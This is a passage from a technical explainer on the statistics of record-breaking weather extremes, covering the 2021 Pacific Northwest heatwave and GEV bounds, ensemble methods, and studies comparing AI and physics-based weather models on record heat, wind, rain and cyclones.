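In a stable climate with independent years, each year is equally likely to hold the highest value, whatever the shape of the distribution. After n years of data, the chance that next year sets a record is therefore 1/(n + 1), or 1.4% after 70 years. Fischer and colleagues calculate that a series of 100 years should contain about 5.2 records, counting the first year, and a series of 1,000 years only about 7.5. Records are still routine across a whole country, because a network of 1,000 gauges, each with 70 years of data, would set about 14 new records in an average year even without climate change.

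Warming raises the chance of heat records. For a bell-shaped distribution with a steady trend, Fischer and colleagues give the approximation

P ≈ 1/m + (ν/s)(2√π/e²)√ln(m²/8π)

where m is the number of years including the new one, ν is the warming per year and s is the standard deviation from year to year. With invented values of 0.02 °C for ν and 2 °C for s, the chance of a record in the fiftieth year rises from 2% to about 3%. The effect depends on the size of the trend relative to natural variation. Between 2016 and 2024, all-time records for daily heat over land were about 4.1 times as frequent as in a stable climate. Records for one-day rainfall, which varies more from year to year, were about 1.4 times as frequent.

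These are averages over many possible histories, but each city has only one actual record. In *Precipitation disaster hotspots depend on historical climate variability*, de Vries, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the yearly chance of exceeding the standing record L as 1 − F(L), where F is the current distribution of yearly maxima. In some of their examples the record lies at the 97th percentile of that distribution, and in others at the 99.9th. In a stable climate, the chance of a new record would be 3% a year in the first group and 0.1% in the second, or 66% and 3% over 35 years.

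A city's rainfall record may be low only because the city has been lucky so far. De Vries and colleagues project that, under moderate warming, the average probability of breaking the record by 2050 rises by 40%, and by up to 75% where the current record is high. They have limited confidence in the exact figures for any one place. Even where warming has a strong effect, the curve fitted to past rainfall is a larger source of uncertainty than the differences between climate models.

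Climate researchers call an extreme "record-shattering" when it beats the old record by a large margin, typically more than one standard deviation. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021) found that the probability of record-shattering heat depends on how fast the climate is warming, not on how warm it already is. Under high emissions, week-long heat extremes that break records by at least three standard deviations become two to seven times more probable in 2021–2050 than in the previous three decades. If temperatures stabilised, these events would become rarer again, although heatwaves would remain hotter than in the past.

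Fischer and colleagues show that in a stable climate, the margins by which successive records are broken tend to grow when the tail is heavy and shrink when it has an upper bound. A large jump in a rainfall record is therefore weak evidence that something new has happened, while a large jump in a temperature record is more surprising. One such temperature jump in 2021 raised doubts about the standard method.

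### The heatwave above the upper bound

In late June 2021, extreme heat over the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada caused an estimated 619 excess deaths in British Columbia alone. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. This average peaked at 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

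Their statistical model allowed for warming by letting the location move with global temperature:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁T(t)

Here T(t) is the global mean temperature in year t, and the scale and shape stay constant. Statisticians call such a model non-stationary. Its return levels apply to the climate of a stated year, so a "100-year event" is ambiguous unless the year is given. Philip and colleagues estimate, for example, that the heatwave was about 2 °C hotter than a 1,000-year heatwave would have been in 1850–1900.

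Even with this adjustment, the curve fitted to data from before 2021 had an upper bound below the observed temperature. Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, a member of the team, told E&E News, in *Heat wave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change*, that temperatures had gone "way above this upper bound." The researchers then included 2021 in the fit and estimated a return period on the order of 1,000 years. That figure is valid only if the event came from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves, in which case the region had extraordinarily bad luck. Alternatively, they wrote, interactions such as feedbacks may have amplified the heat in a way that earlier data do not represent, and the method would then not apply.

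Fitted bounds fail in less famous cases too. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, made 5,400 one-year-ahead forecasts of yearly maximum temperature at 100 places, each from at least 30 years of ERA5 data. In 33 forecasts, the next year's maximum was above the fitted bound, even though the fit gave this a probability of zero. Krakauer also drew artificial samples of 100 values from a curve whose true bound was 5. The median fitted bound was 4.70, and the lowest was 2.83, a level that 1.5% of values from the true curve exceed.

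Krakauer's remedy is to replace the top of the curve with a Gumbel tail, which has no bound:

F(x) = F_GEV(x)^p(x) × F_Gumbel(x)^(1 − p(x))

The weight p(x) is 1 for ordinary maxima and falls to 0 near the top of the distribution. Krakauer scored each forecast by summing the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcomes, so lower totals are better. The ordinary GEV distribution scored infinity because it gave 33 outcomes a density of zero. A pure Gumbel distribution scored 9,132, and the blended curve scored between 8,730 and 8,786, depending on where the blending began. The blend removes false certainty and improves forecasts of ordinary years, but it adds no information about how hot the region can get, because its unlimited tail is an assumption.

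Including the event in the fit, as Philip and colleagues did, gives weight to a value that analysts examined only because it was extreme. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023) warn of this selection bias in *The effect of a short observational record on the statistics*. Leaving the event out, however, discards the most informative observation. They also found that short records generally lead to return levels that are too low, and that the growing effect of climate change has made this worse.

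Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, left 2021 out of the fit and used more of the earlier data. When they fitted each of 438 weather stations separately and allowed only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperatures exceeded the best estimate of the upper bound at 38% of stations. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28%. Letting the parameters vary smoothly across the region, so that each station's curve also used data from neighbouring stations, reduced it to 10.3%. The final version also accounted for how often stations reach extremes in the same heatwave, which reduced it to 3.4%. The 95% intervals for its upper bounds included the observed temperature at every station.

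Much of the apparent impossibility therefore came from using too little data at a time and treating an uncertain bound as exact. But the result is weaker evidence that anyone could have anticipated the heatwave. The team developed its model knowing what had happened, and the drought figure for 2021 is an average for June to August, so it was not yet available in June.

Physical evidence does not settle whether the heatwave came from a separate population. An event can belong to a familiar type and still have no close precedent. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes the heatwave as sharing ingredients with earlier ones, including a strong ridge of high pressure, clear skies and sinking air. But several of these ingredients reached record size together.

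Weather forecasters did much better than the fitted curves. According to Zhang, Risser and colleagues, forecast centres made good predictions of the unprecedented temperatures several days in advance. A weather model, working from the current state of the atmosphere, can accurately forecast an event that lies outside the range of a statistical fit.

### Ways to enlarge the record

The Pacific Northwest study enlarged the record by pooling data from across a region. This method assumes that nearby places have similar tails, or that their tails vary gradually with elevation, distance from the coast and other known features. The assumption fails when different processes cause the extremes in different places, such as on a plain and on a mountain slope that forces moist air upwards. Pooling also adds less information than the number of stations suggests, because 100 stations that record the same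 heatwave have recorded one event. An analyst who treats the stations as independent will report an interval that is too narrow.

In storm transposition, hydrologists take a whole storm observed elsewhere in the region, place its rain over the city or river basin they are studying, and calculate the resulting flood. If planners had moved the August 1975 storm from Zhumadian to Zhengzhou before 2021, their calculations would have included an hour almost as wet as the wettest hour of the 2021 storm, and a much wetter day.

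The method assumes that the storm could have occurred at the new site, and estimating a probability also requires an assumption about how often it would occur there. If a region has had one such storm in 70 years, and a storm placed at random in the region would hit the city one time in 50, the city's return period is 70 × 50, or 3,500 years. Because this estimate rests on a single storm, its 95% interval runs from roughly 600 to 140,000 years. Even that interval is wrong if the original rain depended on mountains that the city lacks.

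Transposition also cannot produce a storm unlike any in the regional archive. Tsao and colleagues tested this with ten years of rainfall data from southeast Texas. They took the most severe 2% of storms, judged jointly by duration and peak intensity, and looked for close matches in several equally large catalogues. Transposed storms matched 3% of these severe storms, while a catalogue of other observed storms matched 33%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, a machine-learning storm generator, and covers one flat region. They caution that their generated storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels.

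A third approach, called UNSEEN ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles"), counts extremes in simulated seasons. Forecasting centres run an ensemble of simulations for every past season, and most of them drift away from the weather that occurred, so researchers can treat them as alternative seasons. For example, 25 simulations of each of 40 past summers give 1,000 simulated summers. If rain exceeds a given amount in ten of them, the estimated yearly probability of exceeding that amount is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Researchers need to fit a curve only for events too rare to estimate by counting.

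UNSEEN assumes that the ensemble members are effectively independent and that the model produces extremes as often and as large as the real atmosphere does. The second assumption would have been doubtful for Zhengzhou, because none of the 50 high-resolution members that researchers ran after the flood reached the observed peak hourly rainfall, and global models have far coarser grids. A thousand simulated summers from a model that cannot produce an hour of rain that heavy would give a precise estimate that is far too low. Researchers check for this by comparing simulations with observations, but the observations contain too few extremes to test the far tail.

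Another limit, Fischer and colleagues note, is that forecasts begin from ocean and land states that have already occurred, so they may miss extremes that need conditions outside recent experience. Long climate simulations can include such conditions. In ensemble boosting, researchers restart the most extreme simulated events with small random changes to see how much worse they could become. This method is good at finding plausible worst cases, but their probability is harder to establish.

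Machine learning makes it practical to run much larger collections of simulations. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) used a fast imitation of a climate model to estimate events as rare as 1 in 100,000 years. Larger ensembles produced higher maximum temperatures, which suggests that the imitation can go beyond its training record. The uncertainty intervals were much narrower for temperature than for rainfall. But they measure uncertainty only within the simulated climate, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the simulation is accurate for heat absent from its training data.

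### What a tool can report from a fit

When a forecast amount is well above anything in 70 years of local data, we can conclude without fitting a curve, with 95% confidence, only that its return period is longer than about 24 years. An amount with a 4.2% chance of occurring each year, or about once in 24 years, still has a 5% chance of not occurring in 70 years. Any stronger claim depends on the assumed tail or on information from elsewhere.

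A tool that uses a fitted curve has two kinds of uncertainty to report. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), which studies heat in France, separates the quantiles of the fitted distribution from those that describe uncertainty about its parameters. A 100-year level of 110 mm is a quantile of the fitted distribution. A 95% interval around that level describes the parameter uncertainty, and analysts can obtain one by refitting the curve to many resampled versions of the record or by a Bayesian calculation. In the invented example, varying only the shape parameter from 0 to 0.2 moves the 100-year level from 95 to 131 mm, and uncertainty about the location and scale would widen that range.

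Resampling a short record does not remove its bias. Patel and Schneider suggest trying a range of plausible values for the shape parameter instead of relying on the best fit. If 30 years of temperatures give a value of −0.6, for instance, they would consider values from −0.6 to −0.3. A tool that follows this advice should not present a fitted upper bound as the highest temperature possible.

A single return period for an hourly rainfall of 201.9 mm would be misleading because the range of estimates is too wide. The shapes in the example give anything from 690 to 720,000 years, and a shape of 0.3 would reduce the lower figure to about 220. The tool could report that the return period is probably longer than a few hundred years and that the data provide no useful upper limit. An official who must decide whether a reservoir is safe may find the reverse calculation more useful, which puts the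 1,000-year hourly rainfall between 123 and 219 mm.

A return period needs a variable, a duration, a place and a year. City meteorologists put the return period of Zhengzhou's rain at more than 1,000 years. For the peak flows at three river gauges, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *A discussion on several hydrological issues of "7·20" rainstorm and flood*, estimated about 30 to somewhat over 50 years. Both estimates describe the same disaster, and a tool that reported only the river figures would have made it look almost ordinary.

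A return period also describes the chance of an event in a typical year, while a manager in an emergency needs the probability for the next few hours. A rainfall total with a yearly chance of 0.1% can become likely once a storm has stalled over the city. A tool should therefore not discard or cap a forecast just because a fitted curve gives it a near-zero probability. In the Pacific Northwest, a cap would have replaced an accurate temperature forecast with one that was too low.

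## Do AI weather models forecast record-breaking events worse than physics-based models?

Researchers have disagreed since August 2025 about whether AI weather models are worse than physics-based models at forecasting records. Physics-based models forecast the 2021 heatwave well, although it broke local records by a wide margin. But the evidence on heat now favours AI models that produce ensembles. The best of them gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Single AI forecasts tend to underestimate how extreme records will be. Results for wind are mixed, and very little of the evidence concerns extreme rain.

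### The claim that AI models cannot extrapolate

The dispute began with a preprint by Zhang and colleagues. The final version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Science Advances in April 2026. The team compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic.

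A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for that grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One hot afternoon can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so the number of separate weather events is much smaller.

The main measure was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, which is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018.

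The AI models also forecast too few records, and different models tended to forecast the same ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. On this interpretation, a network interpolates between past weather patterns, while physical equations can extrapolate beyond them. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same reanalysis.

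Studies usually score AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts. The main comparison followed this practice, so the AI models and HRES were scored against different data. As a check, the team scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis, and HRES again performed better. This is a strong result because GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

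The study is less conclusive about extrapolation. It counts an event as outside the training data if one variable passes its past range at that location, but a globally trained network may have learned from hotter days elsewhere. The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was also trained on data through 2019, which may include days in 2018 or 2019 that exceeded some of the "records" at the same place.

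### Why a perfect average looks wrong on record days

GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, so its forecasts tend towards the average of the plausible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned by minimising absolute error, which favours the median instead. The two are equal when the outcomes follow a bell curve, so in that case the same argument applies to all three models. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that even a perfect average will look too mild if researchers examine only the days that turned out to be extreme. Let Z be the outcome, I the information available to the forecaster and μ the ideal average forecast, E[Z | I]. Over all outcomes, its expected error is zero:

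E[μ − Z | I] = 0

If we keep only outcomes above a threshold u, we discard the milder ones that balanced them, so

E[μ − Z | I, Z > u] < 0

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest average error is 38 °C. A record occurs on 16% of such days, and the temperature on those days averages 41.1 °C, so the forecast is on average 3.1 °C too low. It is 4.7 °C too low on days that beat the record by at least 2 °C, and 6.6 °C too low on days that beat it by at least 4 °C. The error grows almost in proportion to the margin, as it did in the 2020 test, even though this forecast has no cap.

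Evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes favours forecasters who predict extremes too often, a general problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one, and the evaluation would leave out all the false alarms.

This argument weakens the case for a soft cap, but it does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES picked one temperature at random from the correct bell curve in the example, it would also be 3.1 °C too low on average on record days. Its root mean square error would be 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the average forecast, because the random choice adds scatter. HRES may instead have done better because it had better information about the record days, forecast extremes too readily, or was scored against data that were easier to match. The AI forecasts may also have been worse than an ideal average, as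 Zhang and colleagues believe.

### Scores that include false alarms

Researchers can avoid the forecaster's dilemma by scoring probabilities on every day, including those without a record. They use proper scores, on which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating true beliefs. The simplest is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event:

B = (q − o)²

Here q is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

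p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q equals p. Someone who always forecasts a record with certainty scores a perfect 0 when one occurs but the worst possible score, 1, on all other days.

The Brier score ignores how far a temperature passes the record. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole range of values by adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold z:

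CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than z, x is the observed value, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The result has the same units as the forecast. For a deterministic forecast, it equals the absolute error.

Most days are far from a record, so the ordinary CRPS mainly measures everyday skill. The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps only the part of the integral above a threshold. The threshold comes from past data, so it does not depend on the outcome being forecast, and the score remains proper.

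Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate these scores with a local record of 40 °C and a bell-shaped forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecast gives an 84% chance of a new record. The table shows the forecast's scores for two outcomes.

| Score (lower is better) | Observed 43 °C | Observed 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for exceeding 40 °C | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| CRPS | 1.45 °C | 2.44 °C |
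| Threshold-weighted CRPS above 40 °C | 1.45 °C | 0.60 °C |

If the observed temperature is 43 °C, the Brier score is nearly perfect because the forecast gave a high probability of a record. The threshold-weighted CRPS is much worse because the forecast gave only a 2% chance of 43 °C or more. If the observed temperature is 38 °C, the forecast is a false alarm, and its threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.60 °C, as it would be for any outcome up to 40 °C. An evaluation restricted to record days would omit this penalty.

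### The information in a single forecast

Proper scores for probabilities still penalize a deterministic forecast heavily, because they score it as completely certain. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) therefore convert each model's past forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. For each forecast value, their method finds the distribution of outcomes that gives the best CRPS, subject to the constraint that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. They call the resulting score the potential CRPS.

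The conversion removes systematic bias. A model that is always 3 °C too cool gets the same score as an unbiased version because both rank the days in the same order. In a simulation, four forecasts contained identical information but expressed it on different scales. Their root mean square errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52. For real forecasts that started from the same analysis, GraphCast beat HRES on this score for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time examined between one and ten days.

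Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the threshold-weighted CRPS in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For monthly records in 2020, GraphCast scored better than HRES at every lead time and for every variable, including 24-hour rain. GraphCast's forecasts of record events may therefore be too mild, but its higher forecasts still tend to be followed by higher outcomes.

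Potential skill is useful only if forecasters can extract it, and they could not do so the way this study did. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same 2020 outcomes on which they scored it, which forecasters don't have in advance. In a smaller test, they fitted the conversion for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018 and 2019, then applied it to 2020. The ranking largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles of past weather, but at more extreme thresholds the achieved scores generally fell further short of the potential ones. An emergency manager who sees an uncorrected GraphCast temperature just below a warning threshold cannot tell from it that similar forecasts have often preceded hotter days.

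A companion study by the same group, which Biegert and colleagues summarise, helps explain why HRES did well on records. It compared operational versions of three AI models with HRES on records in 2022. All the forecasts started from the same analysis and were checked against it. HRES did best when the evaluation included only observed records. On potential skill over all days, HRES was best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. The AI models forecast records less often, so most of their error came from missed records, while most of HRES's error came from false alarms. HRES's forecasts were therefore more informative at short lead times, but forecasting extremes more often also added to its apparent advantage.

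### AI ensembles and record heat

An ensemble can give a realistic chance of a record even when its average forecast is below the record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They evaluated forecasts of 2022 land temperatures, made half a day to five days ahead, against ECMWF's operational analysis.

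For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of observed records were hotter than all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2's 64 members. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London broke the local record, and every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool even 12 hours ahead.

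Weather services usually correct a raw ensemble before issuing a forecast, so Wessel and colleagues added a common correction that replaces the ensemble members with a bell curve. The curve's mean is a linear function of the ensemble mean plus a seasonal term, and its variance is a linear function of the ensemble variance. They fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records for every 100 forecast, three days ahead |
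|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 148 |
| The same ensemble after correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 did, so bias and insufficient spread caused much of the raw ensemble's problem. But the corrected ensemble missed so few because it forecast too many records. Its Brier score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's.

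The last column covers half of what statisticians mean by tail calibration. A forecast is calibrated in the tail if events above a threshold t occur as often as its probabilities imply:

P(Y ≥ t) = E[1 − F(t)]

The severity of those events must also match the forecast. When Y exceeds t, [F(Y) − F(t)]/[1 − F(t)] should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is usually close to 1, extremes tend to be more severe than the forecast implied. Both AI ensembles came close to meeting the two conditions, so their forecast probabilities of record heat were roughly right on average across the world's land.

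The results were worse when forecasts were compared with weather station measurements. At 5,778 stations, 62 to 63% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, and 50 to 52% were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles. The AI models' Brier scores were 7 to 19% better in forecasts three to three and a half days ahead. Some of the misses arose because the comparison used the nearest grid cell without adjusting for local conditions. Even so, an official who took the hottest member of the better ensemble as an upper limit would have been wrong for about half of the records.

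### Events far beyond the record

Wessel and colleagues measured records against 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data through 2021, so its training data may have included earlier events that broke some of those records. Van Velthoven and colleagues used 1979–2021 as the baseline and also tested whether the AI advantage held as events exceeded the old record by larger margins. They compared WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using ERA5 as the truth and a coarser 1.5-degree grid.

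In two-day forecasts of heat records, the four AI systems had threshold-weighted CRPS values 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Their advantage grew to 55–62% when the researchers raised the threshold from the record to two standard deviations beyond it. In ten-day forecasts, the advantage was smaller, at 2–10% for the record threshold and 26–46% for the higher one.

These figures do not show that the AI ensembles forecast the hottest events better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the ordinary record threshold came from days without a record, when it gave record heat a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble did. For the other three AI systems, 54 to 58% of the gain came from days without a record. At the higher threshold, three of the four AI systems had larger threshold-weighted errors than the physics-based ensemble when the events occurred, but they scored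 better overall because they had fewer false alarms.

A lower false-alarm rate is valuable because unnecessary evacuations are costly and can weaken trust in the next warning, but it does not mean that a model forecasts disasters better when they occur. Evidence about such events is also limited, because only 28 heat cases remained at the higher threshold. Each case was one grid cell at one time, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

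The evidence of skill on observed events was clearer for cold records. At the higher threshold, with 203 cases, WeatherNext 2's average error on these events, measured by the threshold-weighted CRPS, was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

The results for wind varied by system. ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble at every depth and lead time. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast beat it for ordinary records, but not for the most extreme winds at longer lead times. GenCast-mini was consistently worse than the ensemble, by 29% for ordinary records two days ahead. It is a reduced version of GenCast, so this result may not apply to the full model.

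### Rankings change with the version of the truth

ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis often differ in which events are records. On the finer grid that Wessel and colleagues used, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The operational analysis has a grid spacing of about 9 km, much finer than ERA5's, so it resolves mountains and valleys that ERA5 smooths over. The two also come from different versions of ECMWF's model and can differ in average temperature across large regions.

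Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how much this matters for deterministic forecasts. They selected the record-breaking events of 2020 from ERA5, then calculated the errors of the same forecasts for those events against different datasets. The table gives the root mean square errors two days ahead.

| Records | Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
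| Heat | HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat | GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Cold | HRES | 2.51 °C | 1.25 °C |
| Cold | GraphCast | 2.00 °C | 1.69 °C |
| Wind | HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind | GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat and cold, GraphCast has smaller errors than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but larger errors when both are scored against the operational analysis. The same is true of Pangu-Weather and FuXi. When each model is scored against its own dataset, as in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the heat errors are 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast. Part of the original temperature result may therefore reflect the choice of reference dataset. The wind result is more robust, since HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with either dataset.

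The scores of AI ensembles are just as sensitive to which dataset is used as the truth. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their lead over the physics-based ensemble in mountainous areas, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some hours. Both AI ensembles had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but performed worst of all against the operational analysis. AI models reproduce the peculiarities of the dataset they are trained on, so a comparison that uses the same dataset as the truth favors them.

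Station measurements are the best available data for comparing the models, because none of the models trained on them directly. The AI ensembles' smaller but consistent lead at stations is therefore better evidence than their larger lead against gridded data. The station measurements are still not fully independent, since both ERA5 and the operational analysis incorporate station data.

### Does the physics-based ensemble forecast too many heat records or too few?

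Both ensemble studies report an occurrence ratio for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but they define it in opposite ways. Wessel and colleagues divide the observed number of records by the forecast number, so their ratio of 1.48 means that the ensemble forecast about 68 records for every 100 that occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide the forecast number of events by the observed number, so their ratio of 8.31 means that the ensemble forecast more than eight times as many events as occurred.

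The numbers look alike because of how they are defined, but the underlying disagreement is real. The most important difference is probably the threshold. The ratio of 1.48 is for any heat record, while 8.31 is for events at least two standard deviations beyond the record. At that threshold, a few misplaced probabilities can outweigh the 28 observed cases. An ensemble can forecast too few ordinary records but too many very large ones, for example if its model is systematically warmer than ERA5 in places where temperatures vary little.

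The time of day may also contribute. Wessel and colleagues set a separate threshold for each hour, so a warm night can break a record. They found that the physics-based ensemble was much better calibrated by day than by night. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one threshold for both midnight and noon, Greenwich time, which mostly excludes the cooler of the two times.

The choice of dataset used as truth cannot explain the higher ratio on its own. Over land, the operational analysis contained 21 events beyond the higher threshold, compared with 28 in ERA5, so using the operational analysis would make the excess look larger. Neither paper tests which of the other differences matters most. Until someone does, the growing AI advantage for extreme heat is hard to interpret, because part of it may come from the physics-based model having a different climate from the ERA5 data that define the records,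 a possibility Van Velthoven and colleagues raise.

### Tropical cyclones have better tracks but weak winds

The decision to evacuate for a tropical cyclone depends on where the storm will go and how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) assessed the two separately for storms with sustained winds of at least 64 knots (119 km/h), which are severe but need not break any record.

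Each storm's forecasts were scored by converting the ensemble members' predicted positions into a probability map and measuring how much probability lay at the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and the operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

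Its peak winds were too weak, as were GenCast's, while the physics-based ensemble's stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. Developers trained both AI models on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on the operational analysis, but the models' storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. This suggests that the weak winds come from the training data, although the study did not isolate the cause.

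The models learned how wind and pressure vary together. In the operational analysis, the rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.88, and in FGN it was −0.83. However, FGN's storms were too weak. Correcting the wind strength might help, provided that this does not degrade the better tracks.

The test included only storms that had reached hurricane strength, so it could not measure false alarms. The track score left out ensemble members that produced no matching storm, and 12 of the 53 storms had too few matching members to score. Results also differ for other models. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in another benchmark, TCBench, a US physics-based ensemble had better track scores than the AI ensembles it was compared with.

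### Extreme rain remains largely untested

None of these studies compares AI and physics-based ensembles on record rainfall measured by gauges, the test most relevant to a flood like Zhengzhou's. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases and depends strongly on resolution. Of the two ensemble studies of records, one covers only temperature and the other covers temperature and wind. Wessel and colleagues say it remains an open question whether AI models can forecast extreme rain beyond the historical record.

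The best result for AI comes from Biegert and colleagues, who found that GraphCast had higher potential skill on 24-hour rain records. Their test used grid cells about 165 km from north to south, which average away the peak of a city-sized storm. It also used ERA5 as the truth, although ERA5 badly underestimated the Henan rain.

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles from deterministic AI models by slightly changing the starting conditions. They tested the ensembles worldwide and on two events from August 2022, the floods in Pakistan and a heatwave in China. The models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. The added members improved the forecasts, but the ensembles still had less skill than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and an AI model trained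 to produce ensembles. This study also used ERA5 as the truth.

An AI model's success at forecasting record heat is weak evidence that it can forecast record rain. A heatwave covers a large area and varies smoothly across it, so one year provides hundreds of thousands of heat records at individual grid cells. The heaviest rain may fall on a single district for an hour, and a forecast that places it 50 km away can be useless to the city it hits.

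The evidence on heat is also limited. Both ensemble studies cover only 2022, and ECMWF has since given its physics-based ensemble a finer grid. Neither study shows that an AI model can forecast heat unlike anything in its training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. A more direct test is to remove a kind of event from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast such events.

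## Can a model forecast a kind of event removed from its training data?

An AI weather model can forecast an event that is new to one region if it has learned from similar events of comparable strength elsewhere. When researchers removed such events from the training data worldwide, the retrained model forecast storms much weaker than those that occurred. The usual design of networks that predict river flow also puts a mathematical limit on the highest flow they can forecast.

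### Why retrain a model instead of scoring it on new records?

A model's score on observed record-breaking events depends not only on its ability to extrapolate but also on how hard the weather was to forecast, how good the reference data are, and how much the model learned from similar events in other regions.

Researchers separate these effects by training two copies of one model, one on the full record and one on a record without the events of interest. Both copies forecast the same storms from the same starting conditions, so neither the difficulty of the weather nor the choice of reference data can explain a gap between them. Because removing events also leaves less training data, a careful experiment includes a third copy, trained on a record missing an equal amount of other weather.

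Messori and colleagues describe a small-scale version of this test that Scher and Messori ran in 2019. They trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution follows a chaotic path. The network reproduced the path almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but performed very poorly on any part left out of its training.

Running this test on a real weather model takes a lot of computing, because a finished model has already learned from the events and researchers have to train a new one from random weights. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained 25 separate networks, each for about seven days on four A100 processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days for one type of event in one model. They chose FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, partly because it takes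 much less computing to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

### Tropical cyclones without strong precedents

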